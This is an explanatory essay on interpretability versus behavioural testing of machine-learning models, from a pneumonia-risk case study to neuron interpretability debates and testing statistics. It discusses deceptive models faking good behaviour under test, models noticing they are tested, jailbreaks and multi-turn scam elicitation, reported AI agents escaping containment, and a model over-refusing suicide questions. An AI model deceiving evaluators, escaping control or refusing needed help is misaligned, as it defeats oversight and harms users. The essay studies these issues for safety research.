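# Interpretability and better testing for poorly understood machine learning systems: what each can deliver

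## What it means for a learned system to be poorly understood

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it down. Spam filters, medical risk scores, image classifiers and chatbots are all made this way. Their builders can usually describe how they trained the system and how well it scores, but often cannot state what rule it follows or how it will act in a situation nobody has tried. Researchers have responded with methods for examining the inside of these systems and with stricter tests of what they do. The case for either depends on what exactly people fail to understand.

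### Written programs and trained models

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) illustrate a written program with a simplified aircraft autopilot that lifts the nose if it drops and rolls a little right if the plane banks left. When the plane behaves unexpectedly, an engineer can find which condition triggered which action. A trained model starts without such rules. Its designers choose a general formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure sets them. In the simplest kind of model, a linear model, each weight has a plain meaning. Rudner and Toner's example predicts a salary by multiplying age by one weight and years of schooling by another, so anyone who looks at the two weights can see how age and schooling affect the prediction.

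A neural network loses that direct link. The network that Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained for *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* is small enough to describe whole. It took in 63 numbers about a patient, such as age and blood pressure. These went to a layer of eight neurons, which are small units of arithmetic. Each neuron multiplied every input by a weight, added up the results and passed the sum through a smooth curve f:

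activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₃x₆₃)

The neuron's output is called its activation. A final unit combined the eight activations into one estimate, between 0 and 1, of the patient's chance of dying in hospital. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations change with each patient. Modern networks stack many such layers and have millions or billions of weights.

The training procedure fed in a past patient's record, compared the output with the actual outcome (0 for survival, 1 for death) and adjusted the weights to bring the output closer to that outcome. It made 20,000 passes through the records of 9,847 patients, which took about a day on a workstation of the period. The researchers chose the inputs, the number of neurons and the measure of error, but nobody decided what any of the eight neurons should respond to or specified how blood pressure relates to risk.

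Developers check how well a trained model works with behavioural tests, in which they give it inputs and judge its outputs without looking inside. The most common is a held-out test, which scores the model on data set aside before training. Behavioural tests need only black-box access, which covers inputs and outputs, while white-box access adds the weights and activations. Both terms describe what an examiner can access, and an examiner with white-box access may still not understand the model. Rudner and Toner think "black box" is a poor name for the difficulty with neural networks, because researchers know the arithmetic and can look up every number. But researchers don't know how those numbers connect to the concepts people care about, which makes it hard to explain, for example, why a model mistook a cat for a dog.

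### Three things people may not know

Someone who calls a system poorly understood may mean that nobody knows the rule it follows overall, why it gave a particular output, or what it will do with inputs or in situations unlike those of its training and testing. A person can know any one of these without knowing the others. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, imagines an image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. It may learn to label everything orange a basketball, and it would still do well on held-out pictures from the same collection.

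If an engineer recolours the ball in one photograph and the label changes, she knows that colour decided that output. She does not know the overall rule, since shape might decide the label in other pictures. Suppose instead that she knows the rule, say "basketball if a fifth of the picture is orange", and a customer complains that the system labelled his cat a basketball. Without the photograph she cannot tell him why, because the cat may be ginger or may be lying on an orange sofa. She also cannot predict how often the system will fail in a shop that has not used it before, because that depends on how much orange the shop contains. But if a programmer has added a line of ordinary code that returns "no answer" for any picture below a set brightness, she knows what the system will do in the dark, even if she knows neither the rule nor the reason for any daytime label.

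*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) draws a similar distinction, taken from the philosopher Creel, between three levels of transparency: the high-level rules a system follows, how its parts carry them out, and what happened in a single run. *Contextual Trust* (2023) explains why understanding one level is not enough to understand the next. Programmers can implement the same rule in many ways, so knowing the rule is not enough to know the implementation, and neither one specifies the input data and hardware of a particular run. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) treats why training produced these particular weights as a separate gap in understanding. This gap remains even for designers with full access to the learning process, though closing it would probably help explain the predictions too.

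### Secrecy, randomness and size

This kind of opacity is different from secrecy. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites the scholar Burrell's list of three sources of opacity: scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. A company can end its secrecy by publishing the weights, and a layperson can overcome technical illiteracy through study, but the trained network is still hard to understand because of its scale and complexity. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes the weights as open to inspection but not surveyable, meaning that a person can read any of them and still not grasp how together they turn an input into an output.

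A poorly understood system is not necessarily a random one. A fair die is well understood, even though nobody can predict its next throw. With its weights fixed, the pneumonia network returned the same estimate for the same patient every time, yet Cooper and colleagues still found it difficult to see what it had learned. Chance does affect which weights training arrives at, and many chatbots also pick their words partly by chance, but removing it would not make the learned rule easier to understand.

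The pneumonia network had only about 600 weights. Cooper and colleagues also tried a method on the same patients that had 620,362 parameters because it kept the whole training set, but its procedure fits in one sentence: find the 400 past patients most like this one and report the share who died. A third method produced lists of if-then rules that averaged 475 parameters, close to the network's size, and a doctor could read any of the rules. Size can still matter, since Lipton points out that a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact network. But the pneumonia network was hard to understand because no single weight amounted to a medical statement. *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026) calls this semantic opacity and holds that a model can have it even when someone can trace every step of the computation. Researchers dispute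 whether single neurons in larger networks carry a readable meaning.

### The pneumonia model and the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, the doctors and computer scientists in the pneumonia study wanted to identify patients who could safely stay at home, which would cost less and be more comfortable. They had the records of 14,199 adults treated in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11 percent of whom died. They used a random 70 percent of the records for training and held out the rest for testing.

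Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recall in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but Cooper and colleagues had found that the error rates of all eight methods on these records were within one percentage point of each other. One of the eight was the rule learner, which Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. A typical rule predicted low risk if the patient was under 23 and had blood oxygen above 47.5. Caruana (2017) recounts in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that one night the program produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Neither of the papers from the 1990s mentions this rule, so the only evidence for the story is the account of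 Caruana, who worked on the project, and the fact that he and his colleagues later found the same pattern in the same records.

The doctors on the project regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but they concluded that the rule was probably a true pattern in the data. Asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals tended to admit them at once, often straight to intensive care. That care worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients. This explanation was expert judgement rather than measurement, because the 46 findings in the records included nothing about treatment after admission. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that a model retrained with data on that treatment would probably show asthma raising the risk.

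The held-out test could not have exposed the problem because its patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care. The asthmatics among them had also done well, so a model that gave them low risk scores was correct. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 in 100 asthmatics in the records died, but 20 in 100 would have died if they had been sent home. A model that predicts 5 percent for each of them has an average squared error of 0.0475 on the test. A model that predicts 20 percent, the figure a doctor needs before sending anyone home, has an error of 0.07 and so looks much worse. Testing on more patients from those hospitals would have produced the same ranking.

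The researchers knew that their data had a gap. Ambrosino and colleagues noted that their model had actually learned to predict the risk of dying in hospital. Cooper and colleagues stated that they needed to assume that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. That assumption fails for asthma. The ideal data would have come from assigning patients to hospital or home at random, which the researchers rejected as unethical.

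If the model had guided admissions, it would have marked asthmatics as low risk and suggested treating them at home, without the care that had lowered their risk. Some would probably have died who would have lived in hospital. The rule described the records correctly but was wrong for deciding admissions, because following it would have changed the care asthmatics received and made the scores inaccurate. Caruana adds that the same scores would suit an insurer who wanted to know how many patients would survive, because that estimate should include the effect of good treatment.

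The team inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma rule because the rule learner had learned it from the same patients. Nobody had read the rule out of the network itself. They could have repaired the network for asthma, for instance by retraining it without asthmatics. According to Caruana and colleagues, they rejected it because they feared it had learned other patterns of the same kind that nobody had seen. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team instead chose logistic regression, a weighted sum much like the linear model above. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could find the asthma weight and change it by hand.

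Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the records with a more flexible model that people could still read. It adds up separate terms:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one finding, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of findings. A doctor can look at every term as a graph. The model had 56 terms and did slightly better than logistic regression on the held-out patients. Given a random patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died 85.7 percent of the time, compared with 84.3 percent for logistic regression. The graphs again showed lower risk for patients with asthma. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. The 1990s project had not noticed these two patterns, so the worry about unseen patterns was justified.

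The researchers could easily repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the score. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) reports deleting the term from a later model of this type, which then gave asthmatics an average risk, and notes that their true risk may be higher. Nothing in the model, however, showed that the asthma graph was a mistake and that the cancer graph, which raises the risk, was sound. The researchers could read the model's overall rule and the reason for any patient's score, but they had to learn from doctors that asthmatics would fare badly at home.

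People commonly propose two ways to avoid such surprises. The first is interpretability, which from here on means methods that use a model's internal numbers, and not only its outputs, to explain or detect what it does. The second is better behavioural testing, which goes beyond a held-out share of the same data and tries the model in conditions closer to those of its use. These are pre-deployment tests when developers run them before releasing or using a model. For pneumonia, Cooper and colleagues outlined a trial in which randomly chosen doctors would see a model's advice when deciding where to treat a patient and others would not, so that researchers could compare the two groups of patients' outcomes.

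## The argument for looking inside and testing harder

People who call for both interpretability and stronger testing usually reason in four steps:

1. Nobody can say what these systems compute.
2. A system that nobody understands may act well where people have checked it and badly elsewhere.
3. Some failures do damage that nobody can repair.
4. Interpretability and stronger tests each reduce the uncertainty about how a system will act.

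They conclude that developers need both before they put such a system to high-stakes use.

The pneumonia network illustrates the first three steps. Its makers could not read the rule it had learned, it scored well on patients who had received hospital care, and a death caused by sending a patient home cannot be undone. The conclusion is weaker for systems whose damage can be repaired. An email provider, for example, can release a spam filter it does not understand, wait for complaints and retrain it. A company that publishes a language model's weights cannot correct its mistakes this way, because everyone who downloaded a copy keeps it.

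### Amodei's case for interpretability

The strongest statement of the argument is Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. He starts from the fact that developers set the conditions for training a model but do not design the structure of billions of numbers that results. When a model summarises a financial document, its makers cannot say precisely why it produced one word rather than another. They also cannot predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out.

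Deception is Amodei's main example. Someone testing a model for deception has to judge it by its behaviour, which a deceptive model would fake. Amodei compares this to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. He makes a related point about jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into giving help its developers want it to refuse, such as help with making a biological weapon. Developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, and there are a huge number to try. If they could see inside the model, he thinks, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has.

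Amodei granted that nobody had solid evidence of models lying or seeking power in natural conditions, as opposed to experiments that steered them towards it. He blamed this partly on opacity, because nobody could catch a model in the act of planning to deceive. An honest model would also leave nothing to catch, so the lack of evidence does not favour his worry. Later evidence about behaviour comes from *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of news coverage, which relays an MIT Technology Review report that in the summer of 2026 swarms of AI agents (models that act through software tools) broke out of their containment and caused disruption on the public internet, often without the knowledge of the companies that built them. These incidents support the claim that systems can act badly outside the conditions people have checked, but they do not show whether a better view of the internals would have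 prevented the trouble.

The four steps also don't show that developers need both methods, since either interpretability or stronger testing might reduce the uncertainty enough on its own. Amodei fills this gap in a footnote that compares interpretability to a held-out test. Training can reward a model for seeming well behaved, and a behavioural test may then miss the problem because it measures the same outward signs. Examining the internals gives an independent check, provided that nobody has trained the model to look good on it. He therefore advises developers not to train production models on interpretability results, or consult those results too often while adjusting a single model.

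How much an internal check adds to behavioural testing depends heavily on whether the two fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10 in 100 dangerous models and an internal check misses 30 in 100. If their failures are independent, 3 in 100 get past both. If every model that gets past the tests also gets past the internal check, 10 in 100 still get through, the same as with the tests alone.

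Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. He also expected extremely capable systems as early as 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates they might well arrive before interpretability was reliable. He did not want governments to mandate internal checks yet, because nobody knew what a law should require. He preferred disclosure rules, along with limits on chip exports to China that might gain a year or two. He said openly that Anthropic hoped interpretability would give it a commercial advantage, which is a reason to compare his optimism with other people's views.

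### Superposition

Amodei's claim that nobody can say what these systems compute rests partly on what his colleagues saw in single neurons. Some neurons in language models responded to one word or idea, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of them. The researchers explained this by superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with a combination of neurons.

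Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a small example. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Neuron 1 has no meaning of its own because it fires for both cat and chair. The number of possible pairs grows from three with three neurons to 499,500 with 1,000.

The economy comes at a price. An earlier post on the same blog, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, describes two neurons that represent five concepts, and warns that a network might mistake dog and heart together for apple. The arithmetic is easy to follow if the five concepts are five arrows of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle at 72 degrees. One neuron's activation gives the horizontal position and the other's gives the vertical. To measure how strongly a concept is present, a later part of the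 network multiplies the two activations by the coordinates of that concept's arrow and adds the results. If only dog is present, the measurement for dog is 1. For apple, its neighbour on the circle, it is cos 72°, or about 0.31, which is low enough to ignore. Now let dog and heart, the neighbours on either side of apple, be present together:

measurement for apple = cos 72° + cos 72° ≈ 0.62

measurement for dog = 1 + cos 144° ≈ 0.19

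Interference between concepts that share neurons can make a network detect an apple where there is a dog. Superposition therefore works only if the concepts that would interfere seldom occur together. A network could use the same neuron for cats and carburettors simply because few inputs contain both, and a researcher would learn almost nothing from the overlap. For this reason, much of the field stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

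### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known example came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. One of its neurons fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that presented this neuron as a mixture of unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata, by then a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew that reading in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

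Cammarata now describes the neuron as a detector of V shapes, which a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle have in common. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* lists two more triggers, a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner, and reports that round shapes inhibit the neuron. A Dobermann's face does not activate it, according to the Hindustan Times. A clever observer can find a common theme in almost any two pictures, so a theme is somewhat more credible if it also predicts the response to pool tables and Dobermanns. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars. If it fires more for a cat than for another equally sharp V, "V shape" is an incomplete description of what it detects.

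He makes a similar case about the model as a whole. The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed almost entirely unreadable, which he attributes to flaws in the network's design and weak tools for examining it. When he trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later design improvements, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, which larger versions divided among several neurons. According to the theory of superposition, the neurons in the small versions should have combined unrelated things instead.

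He proposes that a neuron in a language model starts by detecting one pattern and adds related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". An observer who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron detected a random mixture of patterns.

His main figures come from Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", because they may do different jobs. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of the poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weak responses an examiner includes. For example, a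 neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons by its most generous measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent does not compare like with like. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of 500 randomly sampled neurons from that model. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points, so chance does not explain the rise. However, the measure changed along with the tools, and "one main meaning" may be an easier standard to meet than the one used in 2023.

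### The replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to that standard. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and several of Cammarata's examples still look mixed to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

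Two others were harsher in MIT Technology Review's report, as *Media Monitor* relays it. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the post amounts to little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the most advanced models. His figure and Cammarata's 90 percent refer to different things. Cammarata counts neurons to which he can attach a description, while Hilton is talking about how the model works, which includes how the neurons combine to produce an answer. Someone could describe every neuron and still understand very little of how the model works. There is no agreed way to measure that broader understanding, so 0.01 percent is better read as "almost nothing" than as a measurement.

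Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. He promised technical results, and the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November 2026. It reports that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation". Checking whether a description predicts when a neuron fires is a better test than whether the description sounds convincing, because a vague description will predict poorly. The paper also discusses a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Such modes make it harder to rule out a rare failure, because an examiner who looks at typical examples will seldom see the second mode.

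Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors, all at Goodfire, which investors valued at 1.25 billion dollars in February 2026. OpenAI has held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Support from outside the company therefore carries particular weight, and some came two weeks later from a research programme at Anthropic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

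One example shows why people had disagreed about the same neurons. A neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron looks like it responds to an arbitrary mixture of topics, and an automated description of what activates it does not mention John.

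This work is strong evidence against the view that most neurons are meaningless jumbles, but much weaker evidence that anyone can now say what a whole model computes.

### From readable neurons to a predictable system

Even if Cammarata is right and researchers label every neuron accurately, they would still need to know what the neurons do together. The Hindustan Times illustrates Nanda's worry with a neuron for pointed objects that, together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Neither label would suggest such a plan. GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has 307,200 neurons and therefore about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. Most pairs will be irrelevant, but researchers would have to find the ones that matter.

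Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent concepts related to that fact. A person can therefore interpret the individual neurons, but no single neuron determines the answer. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons that seemed relevant to harmful text as detectors. These did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so someone who only wants to catch harmful text may do better with a trained classifier, even though its workings are harder to interpret.

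Ordinary software raises the same difficulty. Engineers can read every line of the aircraft autopilot in the previous section, but they would still test it in a simulator before trusting it with passengers, because rules can interact in ways their author did not foresee. Reading the code can settle some questions without a test, such as whether any rule shuts down the engines. To rule out a behaviour in a language model in the same way, a researcher would have to show that no combination of neurons produces it, and a list of labels is far from enough to show that.

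The first step of the argument should therefore claim only that researchers cannot yet say how a large model's parts together determine what it does, although they can increasingly say what the parts respond to. This weaker claim is enough for the rest of the argument. If Cammarata's findings hold up, they would even help Amodei's case, because interpretability would take fewer resources and its results would be easier to check.

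### Trusted black boxes

A different objection is that nobody understands these systems, but that this doesn't matter much. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Amodei calls the present lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, but Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that people ran steam engines long before thermodynamics explained them. With both aspirin and steam engines, people relied on a record of results.

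The philosopher Maya Krishnan (2019) develops a version of this argument in *Against Interpretability*. She finds the concept of interpretability unclear and argues that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination, which they can often pursue more directly. An employer who worries that a hiring model discriminates can compare its decisions across groups of applicants without examining how it works internally. The pneumonia case offers some support. With enough patients, the trial that Cooper and colleagues outlined could have revealed any deaths the model's advice caused among asthmatics, without anyone inspecting the model's weights.

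Medicine also shows how an appealing explanation can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors expected certain drugs to save lives after a heart attack because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often preceded sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients who received one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, but they also made patients more likely to die. A researcher who has correctly identified one mechanism in a model could similarly be wrong about how it affects the model's overall behavior.

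The usual reply is that this kind of validation assumes stable conditions. The aspirin in a pharmacy has the same chemistry as the aspirin in the trial, it acts on similar bodies, and the packet limits the dose. General-purpose language models lack this stability. Their makers replace them every few months, users may ask them for almost anything, and some users deliberately search for inputs that make them fail. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which a tablet cannot do. The record of steam engines is less reassuring than it sounds, because boilers burst and killed people while engineers were still learning. Society could absorb those accidents because each one was local and engineers could make the next boiler stronger.

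A good trial may be enough for a model that does one narrow job, if its users can test it in the conditions of that job and correct its mistakes. The claim that developers always need both interpretability and better testing is therefore too strong. It applies best to systems that constantly meet new conditions and can do lasting harm. A record of good results covers only a small part of what these systems will face, and interpretability is one of the few ways to learn something about the rest.

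### Models that are readable from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build models that people can read from the start, rather than trust a black box or try to explain it. She criticizes the separate, simpler explanations that many developers attach to finished models. An explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the user cannot tell which ones.

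One of her examples is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. American courts have used a secret commercial formula called COMPAS for this. Rudin presents a three-rule model that is about as accurate on Florida data. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Anyone can check this model and dispute it, for instance by objecting to the use of age. Rudin holds that when the inputs are meaningful, like these, developers often give up little or no accuracy by choosing a readable model. The pneumonia records fit her view, since the readable methods predicted deaths about as well as the neural network did.

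Language is much harder to model this way. A patient's age means the same thing in every record, but the effect of a word depends on the words around it, and "not" can reverse the meaning of a whole sentence. A model with one readable term for each pair of words in a vocabulary of 50,000 would need about 1.25 billion terms, and it would still ignore word order and anything that depends on three or more words at once. The readable models that work for medical records have no obvious counterpart that can write an essay or a program.

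Some researchers want to keep the large network but constrain how it works. In SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*, Bryon Aragam argues that developers can build as deep a network as they like and "still have interpretability baked in from the beginning". Developers can attempt this by forcing the network to pass its information through concepts people have named in advance. They then have to anticipate every concept the model will need. If they add an unlabelled channel for anything they left out, the model's most important computation may happen there.

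Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* reports a 2024 talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, doubted that anyone would ever fully interpret what happens inside them. He hoped for systems that reach an answer through steps people can read. Engineers could then check the result of each step without understanding how the system produced it. This would help only if the readable steps determined the answer.

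## What a passed test shows

A behavioural test tries a model on a limited sample of the enormous range of things people might ask it to do, and the public then tries it on many more. If the model passes every trial, how much that shows depends on how many trials there were and how the testers chose them.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the occasions when people use it, and testers pick n of those occasions at random. One trial is clean with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them are clean is

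P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Testers who have seen no failures can ask how large p could be before a clean result becomes too surprising to believe. By the usual convention, "too surprising" means a chance below 5 percent. The largest believable p therefore satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

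p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a model that passes 10,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. If people use the model a million times a day, that rate means 300 failures a day.

The figure is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. But the test distinguishes these cases poorly. A model that would fail 100 times a day, a failure rate of 0.0001, would still pass all 10,000 trials about 37 percent of the time. Whether that failure rate is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. A translation service can tolerate 100 clumsy sentences a day, but 100 sets of working instructions for a nerve agent would be unacceptable.

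### A billion hours without a failure

Aviation shows what happens when the acceptable rate is very low. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of a critical aircraft system to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Turned around, the rule of three gives the amount of testing needed to support a target rate:

n ≈ 3/p

Showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand computers running day and night. Butler and Finelli (1993) made similar calculations in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and concluded that no practical amount of testing can establish reliability at this level.

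Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered an observer who begins with no view about the failure rate and treats every rate as equally likely. If the system then runs for t hours without failing, the observer's chance of seeing a further s hours without failure is

t / (t + s)

On its own, a test without failures justifies only even odds that the system will run for the same length of time again without failing. After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of getting through the next billion is about one in a million. An observer who already has good reasons to trust the system can expect more, but those reasons must come from outside the test.

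Adding a backup program does not spare engineers the long testing needed to show that a system almost never fails, though they sometimes hope it will. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that engineers cannot simply assume the failures are unrelated. In experiments, separate teams who wrote programs for the same task made mistakes on the same inputs more often than chance predicts. Engineers would have to check that the two programs almost never fail together, and that would take as much testing as they had hoped to avoid.

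Aircraft makers rely instead on evidence about how people designed, wrote and reviewed the software. Much less of that evidence exists for a trained model, because nobody wrote the rule it follows.

### Where the trials come from

The derivation assumed that testers draw their trials at random from the conditions of use. If they don't, the calculated ceiling can be too low. Suppose that one use in 1,000 involves a kind of request the testers never thought of, and that the model always fails on it. The model could then pass all 10,000 trials and still fail 1,000 times a day, over three times the calculated ceiling. Another million clean trials of the same kind would lower that ceiling to three failures a day without reducing the actual number of failures.

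The pneumonia model had this problem because its held-out patients had all received hospital care, while the patients it might send home would not receive that care. In its November 2026 advice on building safety evaluations, Anthropic tells developers to match the test environment to the risk they are making claims about. For example, developers worried about a consumer chatbot should not test it through the programming interface, because the same model may behave differently there.

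The formula also holds only if graders notice every failure. If they catch only 60 percent, the ceiling after a clean test rises from 3/n to 5/n. Developers increasingly use other language models as graders, because people cannot read tens of thousands of conversations. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's paper warns that such graders may overlook harmful information, favour longer answers or prefer models from their own company. A grader might pass an answer because it includes a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts and reporting how often they agree.

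A test can also measure the wrong thing accurately. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would score perfectly on a test that counted refusals, but it wouldn't tell people in a crisis where to find help. Anthropic therefore wants developers to count both harmful answers and needless refusals.

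### Equal scores, different models

Training adds to the problem with new conditions. Many different rules often fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which one the model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

They illustrate it with a textbook model of an epidemic. Each infected person passes the disease on at a rate of β people per day and stays infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone can still catch it, the number of infected people grows as

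I(t) ≈ I₀ e^((β − 1/D)t)

We can therefore estimate only the difference β − 1/D from early case counts. A disease with β = 0.5 and D = 4 and another with β = 0.35 and D = 10 both have a difference of 0.25, so their early curves are identical, and testing on held-out days from the same few weeks could not distinguish them. The later course depends on the product βD, which is 2 for the first disease and 3.5 for the second. At the peak, about 15 percent of the population is infectious in the first epidemic and about 36 percent in the second.

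D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They made 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies had nearly identical accuracy on held-out pictures, but their accuracy varied far more on pixelated ones. Copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease also scored alike on the standard test, but their scores diverged on photographs taken with a type of camera not used for the training data.

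These tests on deliberately changed inputs are called stress tests. The networks of 2020 were small by present standards, and training on much broader data has since made many of these changes less of a problem. But broader data cannot always determine which rule a model learns, and a developer who compares two models only on held-out data may pick the worse one for the job. A stress test can prevent this if its designers thought to include a change that reveals the difference between the models.

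### Searching for failures

Stronger testing partly means searching for failures instead of sampling at random. In red-teaming, people try to make the model misbehave through false claims of authority, role play or repeated rewording. Programs can automate this by keeping the attempts that come closest to success and varying them. Such a search can find in an afternoon a failure that would occur once in ten million ordinary conversations.

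Adversarial test results do not give a failure rate. When OpenAI and Anthropic published results from testing each other's models in August 2025, OpenAI cautioned that its adversarial results were not directly representative of real-world misbehaviour. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but when testers find none, there may still be failures that more skill or effort would reveal.

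The effort needed to break a model's protections can still be a useful measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. AISI still found a way around the protections of every system it tested. Several hours may deter a casual user but is unlikely to stop a determined group, and attackers also improve. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

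Testing with longer conversations can reveal failures that shorter ones miss, because a model may refuse a request at the start but grant it after several harmless-looking steps. Business Standard gives Anthropic's example of a user who asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, and whose questions gradually add up to a romance scam, though no single question reveals the plan. A fixed script cannot react to the model's replies, so Anthropic has a second model play the user, which allows each run to take a different course.

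Anthropic fails the whole conversation if the model gives an inappropriate answer at any point, so the scores are hard to compare with those of single-question tests. If a model answers inappropriately in 1 percent of its replies, and these errors are independent, it will fail about 1 percent of single-question tests but about 18 percent of conversations with 20 replies. The higher figure is more relevant to a user who talks to the model at length.

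### What a failed attempt shows about ability

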